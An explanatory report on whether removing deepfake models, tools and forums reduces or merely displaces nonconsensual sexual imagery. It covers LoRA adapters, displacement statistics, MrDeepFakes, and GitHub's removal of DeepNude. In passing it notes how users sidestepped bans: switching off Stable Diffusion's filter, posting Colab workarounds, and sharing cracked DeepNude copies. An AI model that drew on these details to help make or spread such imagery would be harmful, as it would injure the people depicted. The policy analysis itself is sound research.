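# Do takedowns of fine-tuned AI models and tools reduce misuse or displace it?

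## How open models are modified and shared, and how to tell reduction from displacement

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, is a well-known example, and many language models are also open-weight. People often train these models a little further and publish the result. Many of the modified versions are harmless, but others generate nude images of a particular real person or answer dangerous requests that the original model refused.

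Model hubs (websites where people publish and download models), code repositories and forums have removed some of this material. A takedown is the removal of a model, tool, forum or site by its host, by a company that supplies the host, or by the state. Some people argue that takedowns achieve little because copies survive and users find them, so the activity moves to another place, tool or method, which is called displacement. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They expect added friction (extra time, skill, money or risk) to deter casual users even when determined ones get through.

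Most of the evidence concerns nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history of AI-generated NCII in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nudes of celebrities with a face-swap model. In December 2025, users of the social network X targeted similar people with a completely different tool, the chatbot Grok, making thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

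### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can block a request, filter the answer or close the user's account. With an open-weight model, the user has the weights and can run them on a local machine without going through the developer. Stability AI shipped the first Stable Diffusion with a filter for explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone who had downloaded the system could trivially switch the filter off.

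A base model is the general model that a developer releases. A fine-tune is a version that someone has trained further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who trains a base model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Training a model on photographs of one woman improves its pictures of her in the same way.

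Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the new model is as large as the old one. That made customised models awkward to store and pass around until Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network keeps most of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Take one such matrix, W0, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning adds a change of the same size, d × k numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change needed for any one task is much simpler than that, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices:

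W = W0 + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is much smaller than d or k. Training leaves W0 frozen and adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model starts out identical to the base model. Any later difference comes from training on the new data.

The two thin matrices save space because together they hold r × (d + k) numbers, while the full change holds d × k. In the language model GPT-3, a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 pair for it holds 98,304. Because Hu and colleagues also left most of GPT-3's matrices unchanged, the file they had to save shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculate that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 take up 354 gigabytes in this form, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies.

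A LoRA adapter is a small file that holds two matrices, A and B. Loading it adds their product, BA, to the base model's weights. A user can quickly switch the model to a different task by subtracting BA and adding the product of another pair, so they can keep one large base model and a folder of adapters, one for each style or person.

Training an adapter also takes few images and little computing time. Hawkins and colleagues put the minimum for a model of a real person at about 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Kamachee and colleagues describe an earlier personalisation method, published in 2022, that needed only three to five photographs. The possible targets therefore include anyone with a few pictures on social media or in a school yearbook.

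An adapter is a set of changes to a particular base model and does not work without it. Nearly all files on the hubs for image models are adapters. On Civitai, the main such hub, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that 94 percent of files were adapters and about 4 percent were complete models. They doubt that the base model is the right thing to remove or clean up, because modifiers bring their own training images and mostly do not disclose them. Kamachee and colleagues put more weight on the base model. If a developer filters sexual images out of the training data, somebody must first teach the model to draw nudity, which Kamachee and colleagues consider a real barrier. The two positions are partly compatible, because an adapter made from ordinary photographs supplies a face, while the nudity has to come from the base model or another modification.

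### From the developer to the image site

Kamachee and colleagues describe the path from model to image as a supply chain. A developer trains a base model and publishes it on a hub. Modifiers download it, make fine-tunes and adapters, and upload them, often to the same hub, where others modify them further. Some of these files end up in hosted apps, such as undressing tools, which let users with no technical skill turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. People with some technical skill can run the files on their own computers instead. People then share the images on forums, chat groups and social networks.

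Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hubs the critical bottlenecks because there are few of them and many modifiers, apps and users. A removal by a developer or hub reaches the most people at once, but it is also the furthest from the harm and leaves people the most ways to work around it.

| Link in the chain | Who can take something down | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer, or a hub that carries it | Copies on users' machines and on other hosts |
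| Fine-tune or adapter | The hub or code repository | Downloaded copies, the base model, the training photos |
| Hosted app | App stores, web hosts, payment firms, courts | The model behind the app, rival apps |
| Forum or image site | Its host or another supplier, courts, regulators | The members, their tools, images saved elsewhere |

Ding and colleagues divide the same technologies more finely, into 11 kinds. These include datasets, models, apps, the places where images circulate, and online communities where people teach each other to make deepfakes. They also include search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, developer platforms, payment processors, and suppliers such as cloud hosts and domain-name services. Several of these businesses never handle a model or an image, but an undressing website has trouble making money without a payment processor or staying online without a host.

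Restricting one way of reaching a model can leave others open, and Grok is a small example. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through the Grok chatbot on its network to paying subscribers. Journalists soon found that nonpaying users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and mobile app.

The links between the stages are also poorly understood. Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects undressing apps to the models inside them, because operators say they use AI but don't say which models. So when a hub deletes a model, outsiders can't say with confidence which apps, if any, relied on it. Ding and colleagues leave the knock-on effects of hub bans, such as changes in the number of apps, to future research.

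### Files, use and harm

Deleting a thousand models from a hub changes what people can download there, but it doesn't show whether people make fewer images or whether fewer people get hurt. Those two outcomes have to be measured separately.

Availability is the easiest of these to measure, because hubs list their files and a researcher can count them before and after a takedown. But the count gives every file equal weight, however many people use it. If a hub removes 90 of 100 adapters but most people were using the other ten, availability falls by 90 percent and use barely changes. The count also leaves out files hosted elsewhere and copies that people already have.

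Use means what people do with the files: downloads, images generated, visits to an app, and requests and posts on a forum. Researchers see only part of it. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 15 million downloads of models of real people, but they note that a single download can produce an unlimited number of images and that their total excludes models shared in private communities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted posts and contributors on forums, which leaves out people who view the forums without posting.

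Use can also fall while files remain available, and counting the files would not detect that drop. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on digital piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though the pirated copies were still online.

Takedowns are meant to reduce harm to people, which is the hardest outcome to measure. Surveys capture some of it. In one that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Official reports capture more, but they can rise because people are more vigilant as well as because abuse has increased, and their categories are broad. The main American hotline for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, a total that includes grooming guides as well as images. Neither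 kind of figure can be traced to a particular model or app. Harm also isn't proportional to the number of images, since one fake passed around a classroom may do more damage than a thousand that are never shared. Some harm occurs without any image being made. Ding and colleagues report that schools in Australia and South Korea have let students withdraw their yearbook photos for fear of deepfakes.

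Evidence about a takedown therefore has to be reported with the outcome it measures. A drop in the number of files is weak evidence that use fell, and a drop in use at one site is weak evidence that overall harm fell until someone has checked where the users went.

### Measuring displacement

Displacement can take several forms online. In displacement by place, a modifier whose adapters are removed from one hub posts them on another. In displacement by tool, a person who can no longer find an adapter pays for an undressing app or tries a chatbot. In displacement by method, a person who used to download ready-made adapters may learn to train them. A researcher who watches rival hubs will see only displacement by place.

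Activity can also fall in places where nothing was taken down. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police departments from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, attributes it to deterrence and discouragement. Nearby offenders do not know how far the new risk extends and overestimate it. Similarly, after one forum closes, members of another might post less because they wonder whether theirs is next.

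Net reduction is the fall in activity at the target minus the rise that the takedown caused elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much of that rise the takedown caused, because interest in AI images has been growing anyway and a rival hub might have gained users without it. The usual remedy is to compare against a control, a similar activity that the takedown should not affect, which shows the general trend.

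Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, then at Liverpool University, built this into a measure they called the weighted displacement quotient, which they introduced in 2003 to follow burglary around British neighbourhoods:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is activity at the target, B is activity in the places it might move to, and C is activity in the control. 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the intervention. Dividing by C removes the general trend. The denominator is the change in A relative to C, and the numerator is the change in B relative to C.

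In an invented example, a hub bans adapters of real people. To see whether the ban reduces downloads of these adapters or displaces them, a researcher counts their weekly downloads on that hub and two rivals, using downloads of landscape adapters as the control.

| Weekly downloads (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: the hub with the ban | 1,000 | 400 |
| B: two rival hubs | 500 | 800 |
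| C: landscape adapters | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Before adjusting for the control, the hub's downloads fell by 600 and its rivals' rose by 300, a net reduction of 300. But the control grew by 10 percent, so without the ban the hub would presumably have reached 1,100 downloads and its rivals 550. Compared with those figures, the ban reduced the hub's downloads by 700 and increased its rivals' by 250, a net reduction of 450. Bowers and Johnson call this adjusted sum the total net effect, here calculated using the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's version.

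B/C rises by 0.23, from 0.50 to about 0.73, while A/C falls by 0.64, from 1.00 to about 0.36. The quotient is 0.23 divided by −0.64, or about −0.36, which matches −250/700. For every 100 downloads the ban prevented at the hub, about 36 additional downloads occurred at its rivals.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, explains how to read the quotient's values. A positive quotient means that activity fell nearby as well as at the target, and a quotient above 1 means that it fell more nearby. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that activity was displaced, but by less than it fell at the target. Below −1, activity rose more elsewhere than it fell at the target, so the intervention made things worse overall. These readings assume that activity at the target fell relative to the control. If it rose, the denominator becomes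 positive and the signs swap meaning. If it hardly changed, dividing by a number near zero can produce a very large quotient. Cahill also treats the quotient as descriptive. It has no margin of error, so a value of −0.36 from a few noisy weeks might be chance.

For online takedowns, the worst weakness is that B can miss activity that moves where the researcher can't see it. Suppose that another 500 weekly downloads in the example moved into private chat groups. The true rise elsewhere would then be 750 against a fall of 700, so the true quotient would be about −1.07 and the ban would have backfired. A researcher who can see only the two rival hubs would still report −0.36 and conclude that the ban succeeded.

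Choosing B well is hard even without private groups. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends places that offenders have some reason to go to, that are roughly the same size as the target, and that have no other interventions. If the area is too large, the displaced activity can't be distinguished from what was already there. Cahill drew rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington. Such rings can't be drawn on the internet, where the nearest equivalent is probably the hubs, forums and apps that the same people already know.

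### What policing studies found

Criminologists have tested the decades-old claim that police crackdowns only move crime elsewhere. The largest review that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises is by Guerette and Bowers (2009). They gathered 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to remove opportunities for crime (through better locks or a redesigned tram stop, for example) instead of reforming offenders. Many of the evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, which gave 572 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks, and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's intended target, appeared in 27 percent. Neither appeared in nearly half of the checks, and possibly more.

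Crime moved to another place in 23 percent of the checks for it, while nearby places improved in 37 percent. The pattern was reversed for tactics, with offenders changing tactics in 22 percent of checks and improvement spreading to other tactics in only 12 percent. Offenders changed targets in 33 percent. These percentages measure how often displacement occurred, but not how much crime moved. In a subset of 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts, the crime that moved to nearby places tended to be less than the crime prevented.

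Other reviews point the same way. Eck (1993) found little or no displacement in 91 percent of 33 studies. Hesseling (1994) was less favorable, finding no displacement at all in 40 percent of 55 studies. A later review covered hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on a few small areas. Of the five studies that tested for displacement, none found a substantial amount in the surrounding streets, and four found signs of diffusion. Bowers and Johnson applied their quotient to British burglary schemes in *The geographical movement of a crime* (2003) and judged that diffusion was the more likely result where burglary fell.

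One of the Center's cases shows why a rise at a second site may not be displacement. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, people claimed that the trade had moved to another corner. But the market there sold heroin, was much smaller, and had attracted none of the marijuana dealers.

This is decent evidence that displacement is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about AI models. The Center writes for police departments and offers the research partly to help them answer critics of their projects. It concedes that evaluators miss displacement into other jurisdictions or into offences that are hard to detect. Much online displacement would be of these kinds, because models can be copied and switching to another hub takes a few clicks, whereas a burglar needs transport and local knowledge to move to another neighbourhood.

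The Center's reasons why some offenders don't move may apply more widely than its percentages. Whether people move depends on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives, and how close those are. Career criminals and people who offend for money tend to move, while opportunists tend to stop. By that reasoning, the operator of a paid undressing app should reopen under another name, and someone skilled at modifying models should find another host. A fifteen-year-old who tried an app after seeing an ad on his phone may well not look for a replacement. Kamachee and colleagues emphasize this last group because many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. If they are right, most suppliers could move after a takedown and still lose a good share of their customers.

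### Synthetic controls

The quotient needs only a before and an after figure, but its result depends heavily on the choice of C. Where weekly data exist, researchers can do better with a synthetic control, the method that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro applied to three forums after the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed in 2025. They start with the series they want to study, such as weekly posts in a section for sexual deepfakes, and a pool of series that the event should not have affected, such as sections of the same forum for other pornography. Software then finds the weighted mix of pool series (perhaps 50 percent of one section, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third) that best matches the deepfake section in the months before the event. Carrying that mix forward gives an estimate of what would have happened without the event, and the gap between this estimate and the real series is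 the estimated effect. To check whether the gap could be chance, researchers repeat the procedure on each pool series as if the event had happened to that one, and compare the real gap with these placebo gaps. With nine series in the pool, the real gap would be the largest about one time in ten even if the event had no effect. The method also fails if the event affects the pool. If people who lose their deepfake forum start posting in the control sections, the mix will rise too and hide part of the displacement.

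## MrDeepFakes: created after one ban, closed in 2025

MrDeepFakes was the largest open community for sexual deepfakes, realistic fake videos and pictures that put a real person's face on someone else's body. It combined a video site with a forum, where members traded advice and commissioned videos from each other. It opened in 2018, days after Reddit banned the original deepfake community, and closed in 2025 after losing a supplier. Researchers studied what followed the ban and the closure, and concluded each time that the activity regrouped elsewhere. The evidence on whether the community ended up smaller, larger or the same size is much weaker.

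### From Reddit to a dedicated site

The original community, the Reddit forum r/deepfakes, lasted about two months before Reddit banned it in early February 2018. Twitter and Discord removed deepfake groups around the same time. The oldest post on the MrDeepFakes forum dates from 15 February, about a week after the ban.

*Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) compared posts on the MrDeepFakes forum up to August 2021 with an archive of r/deepfakes and found the new forum much less active. From January 2020 to August 2021, MrDeepFakes averaged 724.5 posts a month, and its busiest month had 953. The average was about 9.5 percent of the activity on r/deepfakes in its busiest month, January 2018, which implies roughly 7,600 Reddit posts that month.

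This is a 90 percent drop, and some of it was probably real. In August 2018 one member lamented that the community had lost many people to the wave of bans. But January 2018 is an awkward baseline because journalists had discovered r/deepfakes only a few weeks earlier, and two months of records are too few to tell whether a crowd that size would have stayed. Timmerman and colleagues also counted only forum posts, which leaves out the videos members uploaded to the other half of the site, deepfake groups on Discord, and a busy, mostly Russian group on Telegram.

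Requests for paid deepfakes also became more frequent. On r/deepfakes, the researchers found 14 in two months, or seven a month. On MrDeepFakes, members opened 70 paid-request threads in August 2021 alone, which Timmerman and colleagues report as a 900 percent increase. That figure relies heavily on one busy month. They counted 448 threads asking for paid sexual videos since the site opened, or about 11 a month, so the average rose by closer to 50 percent. Even so, paid work made up a larger share of a much smaller forum. Sexual material accounted for 98.5 percent of all requests, paid or free.

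Timmerman and colleagues think the ban partly backfired. About half the threads on r/deepfakes dealt with technical problems, as did 42 percent of those on MrDeepFakes. When Reddit removed everything, people who wanted to learn face-swapping for film effects and people who wanted pornography both lost their source of help. Both groups had to rebuild on a site whose main business was pornography.

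Newcomers had few other places to get help. On Stack Overflow, where programmers usually ask questions, a search for the leading face-swap program found 15 questions, six of them answered. Of 30 YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes, 17 linked to the code of that program or a related one, and the program's page had eight links to MrDeepFakes. Members also expected any alternative to disappear. One who had learned a great deal on a Discord server predicted that the server would "get banned eventually".

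The researchers warn that blanket removal can amplify the uses it targets. That is plausible, but they have no comparison group. r/deepfakes was already notorious for nonconsensual pornography, and a paid market might have grown there if Reddit had left it alone. The researchers have better evidence that the bans left people wary and gathered in one place. When they advertised paid interviews on the forum, the offer drew more than 250 views but led to only one interview. Members treated MrDeepFakes as the last safe place for their hobby, so a single closure could later cut them all off.

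### A market with technical support

For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) copied the site's public pages in October and November 2023. By then the site held 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Interest had risen sharply in 2021, when Timmerman and colleagues stopped collecting data, so the quiet forum they observed is weak evidence of the Reddit ban's long-run effect.

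The growth seems to have been mostly in videos and viewers. Han and colleagues collected 43,350 forum posts, compared with about 26,000 found by Timmerman and colleagues in August 2021. That is about 150 new posts a week, slightly below the pace of 2020 and 2021. Of the site's roughly 611,000 member profiles, 1,880 had uploaded anything, and 657 uploaders supplied more than 95 percent of the collection.

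The operators said they allowed videos only of celebrities, defined partly by follower counts on social media. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 fell far below the threshold, including 29 with no online presence at all. Two uploaders had made more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following. The researchers also found one request for videos of a girl the buyer liked and another for videos of the buyer's own partner. Sellers with the site's badge for trusted creators answered both.

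Buyers had posted 830 paid requests and 411 free ones. Sellers replied to 95 percent of the paid requests, typically within 16 hours. Most bargaining happened in private, but 58 posts mentioned a price. Sellers asked $87.50 on average, and the prices discussed ranged from $1 to $1,500. Moderators advised buyers to distrust anything below about $50. Han and colleagues describe a two-tier market in which one-click apps served people who wanted something quick and cheap, while the forum's sellers offered custom work.

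Custom work was expensive because it took skill. A convincing face swap needed thousands of pictures of the target, complicated software and a powerful graphics card. The forum helped with all of these. Members shared ready-made picture sets, nearly always for free, and wrote guides, the most popular with two million views. About 81 percent of question threads received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours, and people with accounts less than 45 days old had started 39 percent of these threads. Only 8 percent of the 326 requests for a new picture set led to a link to a file. Still, Han and colleagues think the quick, friendly help probably made the community grow and the abuse worse.

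Many MrDeepFakes members trained their face swaps on Google's Colab, which lets people run code on Google's computers, partly for free. In May 2022, Google banned deepfake training there. Members complained of interruptions the next month, and others quickly posted workarounds, which some later moved into private messages to avoid Google's notice. Some looked at buying their own hardware or switching to other cloud services, for which there was less advice on the forum. Two years later, some people reported that Colab worked for them and others reported errors. Han and colleagues conclude that such bans don't end the abuse but do make it significantly more expensive, perhaps enough to put off people with less money or skill. They call this evidence anecdotal and have no count of the people who gave up.

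They also found a hint that the law might deter some of the most committed members. When members discussed a possible federal ban in early 2024, one of the site's staff wrote that a ban would let them quit without feeling bad and take up a hobby they could share in public.

### The closure in May 2025

On 5 May 2025, MrDeepFakes displayed only a notice. Its operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data, and that they would not relaunch the site. According to WUSF's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, the closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which penalises people who publish real or fake intimate images without consent and requires websites to remove them.

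It is unclear whether the vote had anything to do with the closure. When 404 Media published *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, it did not know which supplier had left or why. The investigative group Bellingcat (2025) thought the closure seemed related to its own investigation. It had been working with the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish news organisations to identify the people behind the site, which closed soon after the reporters approached a man they considered a major figure in it.

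The supplier may have feared the new law, or the operators may have used the supplier as an excuse after journalists found them. In the first case, the closure would be easier to repeat with other deepfake sites, because web hosts can refuse them service. The second would require an international press investigation of each site.

### Three other sites over 48 weeks

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro wanted to know whether people posted more or fewer sexual deepfakes on other sites after these events. They counted weekly posts on three sites over the 48 weeks from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. They treated the House vote and the closure as one event and dated it to 28 April, the day of the vote, which left 23 weeks of data after it.

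The researchers withheld the names of two of the sites to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum for sexual material, with a section for fakes and deepfakes of adults who meet some standard of fame. Website B is an image board whose users label their own posts, and the researchers followed three of its labels, "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, an anonymous forum, where they measured demand by following the board on which people request sexual images.

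They also counted newly active contributors on Websites A and B, meaning people who had posted nothing in the previous two months. They could not do this for 4chan because its users have no visible identities.

The comparison series, or donors, were other pornographic sections of the same site: 32 on Website A, 65 on Website B, and the remaining adult boards on 4chan. From these the researchers built a synthetic control for each section of interest. They then calculated how much worse this weighted mix matched the section after 28 April:

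ratio = average squared gap after 28 April / average squared gap before 28 April

A high ratio means the mix matched the section closely before the date but poorly after it. For posts on Website A the ratio was 79, so the typical gap was about nine times as large after the date as before. For the placebo tests, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro calculated the same ratio for each donor, excluding those with too little activity or a poor match. A section that ranks first among 27 has a p-value (the probability of a result this extreme by chance) of 1/27, or 0.037.

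| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes: new contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": new contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
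| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board: posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The gain in Website A's deepfake section equals about half the section's average over the study, which was about 1,500 posts a week. The gain on 4chan's request board is about a third of that board's average, and the gain in Website B's AI category is about a ninth of its average.

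The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen 4chan threads and classed 86.1 percent as requests for fake sexual images, such as undressing a woman in a photo or swapping her face into a sex scene. They read only the text, so they may have missed some context. Many posters described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate, and most targets seemed to be private individuals.

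Two of the seven series showed no significant change. Posts under "Fakes" on Website B kept growing much as the synthetic control predicted. Posts under "Celebrities" fell below the prediction, but seven of the placebo sections had more extreme results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also tried to count new contributors under these two labels but discarded the results, because no mix of donors matched the earlier weeks well enough.

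They conclude that regulatory pressure and the closure moved activity to other sites and did not suppress it. Posting of sexual deepfakes did not collapse on any of the three sites after the vote and the closure. If either event had scared off most of the people who post such material, a drop should have appeared at some point in the 23 weeks. The data give much weaker support to the claim that the events caused the increases.

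### Did the closure cause the rise?

Website A has the clearest deepfake section and is the best test of displacement, but its rise in posts began too early. The number of posts began to exceed the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, but MrDeepFakes didn't close until May. MrDeepFakes members could conceivably have anticipated the new law and moved early, but they are unlikely to have known in March that a supplier would pull out.

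Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro noticed the problem and ran the analysis again with an earlier date, 16 March. That was Ofcom's deadline for websites to assess their risks from illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 new contributors a week, but the ratio for posts jumped from 79 to 635. They take the stable gap as a sign that the result is robust. The section did outgrow its match, but the much higher ratio suggests that the break came closer to mid-March than to the end of April, which weakens the case that the House vote or the closure caused it. The researchers accept that they can't separate anticipation of the American law from the effect of British enforcement.

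There may have been no break. The deepfake section was below its synthetic control in November and December 2024 and above it by spring, but that would also happen if the section were simply growing faster than the rest of the forum. It was certainly growing fast, since about 75,000 of the 104,000 posts in its history date from roughly the year of the study.

The same worry applies to Website B. The donors are ordinary pornographic categories, so they can account for changes in the site's general popularity but not for improvements in AI. If a better image generator came out in June, it would increase posts under "AI-generated" but not posts of amateur photographs. The placebo tests can't rule this out, because they show only that the AI category behaved unlike the others. Posts in that category dipped slightly until the middle of June and then climbed steeply for a month, which is a late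 rise if it came from people who lost their usual site on 5 May. The number of new contributors increased straight away, which fits displacement better, but by only 11 a week.

The labels on Website B are another difficulty. MrDeepFakes specialised in fake videos of celebrities, so its former members would most naturally have posted under "Fakes" and "Celebrities", but neither label rose significantly. They may have chosen "AI-generated" instead. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concede that users may have changed how they label posts, for example to avoid "Fakes" and "Celebrities". If so, some of the rise in "AI-generated" could be posts that would previously have carried those labels. The AI label also covers anything that people make with AI tools, which could include pictures that show no real person.

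An outage makes the timing on 4chan hard to interpret. The whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. Activity did not return to its earlier trend until around 19 May, so the site was still recovering in the first weeks after the supposed cause. The request board recovered more strongly than the other boards and kept rising. After eleven days of being unable to ask for images, people who make requests may have returned sooner than people who browse, but that would not easily explain a gap between the boards that lasted into September.

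The statistical evidence is also weakest for 4chan. With only nine donors left after filtering, the smallest possible p-value was 0.1, so no increase, however large, could have met the usual 0.05 threshold. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the result as significant because it reached the lowest possible value. The people who make requests on 4chan also seem to want something different from what MrDeepFakes offered. They mostly ask for free images of women they know, while MrDeepFakes had a poorly enforced rule against deepfakes of private individuals.

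The result combines the vote and the closure, which could have had opposite effects on posting. A new criminal law might discourage people from posting on every site, while the closure sends the most determined ones to Website A. A gain of 737 posts could then be, for example, a loss of 300 from the law and a gain of 1,037 from the closure. The researchers don't claim to separate the two effects, so their result can't rule out a deterrent effect from the law. Other things also changed in the same weeks, including the rules on the model hub Civitai.

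The law may also have affected the donors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, and several donor sections on Website A exist to share material from paid platforms such as OnlyFans. If people in those sections became more careful, the synthetic control would fall and the gap would widen, even with no additional deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro assume that the Act mainly affected the deepfake sections and do not test for an effect on the donors.

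### Growth or migration

Even if the events caused all these increases, the study would not show a net change, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro do not subtract the activity lost at MrDeepFakes. They measure the rise elsewhere and control for the general trend, but they have no weekly figures for MrDeepFakes itself.

One total of 48,734 posts for MrDeepFakes is credited to Han and colleagues, but their 2024 text reports 43,350 forum posts and, separately, 42,986 videos. Those records run from February 2018 to November 2023, or about 300 weeks.

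48,734 posts / 300 weeks ≈ 162 posts a week

Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, about 4.5 times the 162 that MrDeepFakes lost. If every MrDeepFakes contributor had moved to Website A and kept posting at the same rate, they would account for only 22 percent of that gain. Bowers and Johnson's displacement quotient is therefore about −4.5, far below the −1 threshold at which an intervention does more harm than good. Taken literally, this means each post lost from MrDeepFakes led to four or five new ones on Website A.

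Publicity could have a similar effect. One MrDeepFakes member quoted by Timmerman and colleagues believed that 100,000 people had tuned in because of media coverage, and American and Canadian news outlets reported the 2025 closure. But the simpler explanation is that most of the gain would have happened anyway, because making a fake had become much easier. In 2023 Han and colleagues were already finding links on the forum to programs advertised as needing only one picture of the target, and people who use such programs have little need for a forum of experts.

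The average of 162 may be too low, because the site was busier in its later years. Forum posts stayed near 150 a week, but video uploads increased after 2021. Even if members had uploaded all 42,986 videos since January 2021, that would be about 290 a week, or 440 with forum posts, which is only 60 percent of Website A's gain of 737. To match that gain, MrDeepFakes uploads would have had to double again between late 2023 and the closure. Nobody has published counts for those 17 months, so that can't be ruled out.

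The number of contributors supports the same conclusion. Website A gained an extra 111 new contributors a week for 23 weeks, or about 2,560 in total, more than the 1,880 people who had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Some people were probably counted twice because they returned after a two-month break. Others may have been among the hundreds of thousands of MrDeepFakes members who only watched, and started posting after they lost their usual supply. That would be a kind of displacement, but it would also turn viewers into contributors.

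The mismatch is even larger on 4chan. In more than five years, the public request sections for sexual videos on MrDeepFakes collected 5,145 posts, including replies. The request board on 4chan gained more than that every two weeks, so the increase can't have come mainly from people repeating requests they used to make openly on MrDeepFakes.

All these comparisons count posts, which vary in content and in the effort they take. A post on MrDeepFakes might be a question about software, while a video there might have taken days to make. On Website A as a whole, the average post comes with about nine pictures, videos or links. A site could therefore gain hundreds of posts a week from people spending a few minutes on each, while a much smaller number of skilled sellers lost a place to advertise.

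Those sellers may also have moved without appearing in any of the counts. A quarter of the video descriptions on MrDeepFakes invited viewers to get in touch privately, often through Telegram, Discord or email, and 15 percent of the paid requests in a sample asked for private replies. Sellers who already had a list of customers could carry on after the closure without posting on a public forum. So the counts from the three sites may overstate how much of the growth came from MrDeepFakes and also miss much of the business that did move.

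Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors, not views, so their data also don't show whether viewing fell, or by how much. By late 2023, visitors had watched the site's videos 1.5 billion times, or about five million times a week on average. Some of the videos surely survive elsewhere, but viewers now have to find them, and beginners have lost the guides and the people who answered questions within hours.

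## GitHub and the removal of DeepNude and face-swap code

MrDeepFakes hosted the main guide to DeepFaceLab, a free face-swap program, but the program was on GitHub. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned website where programmers publish source code in repositories, which are project folders that others can read, download and copy. In 2019 the company Deeptrace traced the code behind most of the world's amateur deepfakes to eight GitHub repositories, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

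Because so few projects were involved, GitHub looked like a good place to intervene. It removed copies of an undressing program called DeepNude in 2019 and adopted a rule on deepfake tools in 2024. Copies of DeepNude were back within days, and face-swap code is still easy to find. There are no good figures for how many people used this code before and after GitHub acted.

### DeepNude and its copies

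DeepNude appeared on 23 June 2019, and its anonymous maker sold it for $50. It needed only one picture of a woman and a click, far less than a face swap does.

Motherboard, which first reported on DeepNude, wrote that the program's maker stopped offering downloads a day after its story. "We don't want to make money this way," he explained, adding that some copies would surely spread. Poynter (2019) dates the announcement to 27 June, about four days after the launch. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a report for the security company Sensity, states that DeepNude's website had received more than 500,000 visits and 95,000 downloads by the time it went offline. It adds that, despite the maker's statement, the creators sold the DeepNude licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 three weeks later.

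The withdrawal removed the easiest way to get the program when publicity was at its height, which probably kept many new people from using it. It did not affect the copies people already had. By 2 July, people were sharing cracked versions and decompiling the program to recover readable code. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported that some developers wanted to build improved versions or release the code to everyone.

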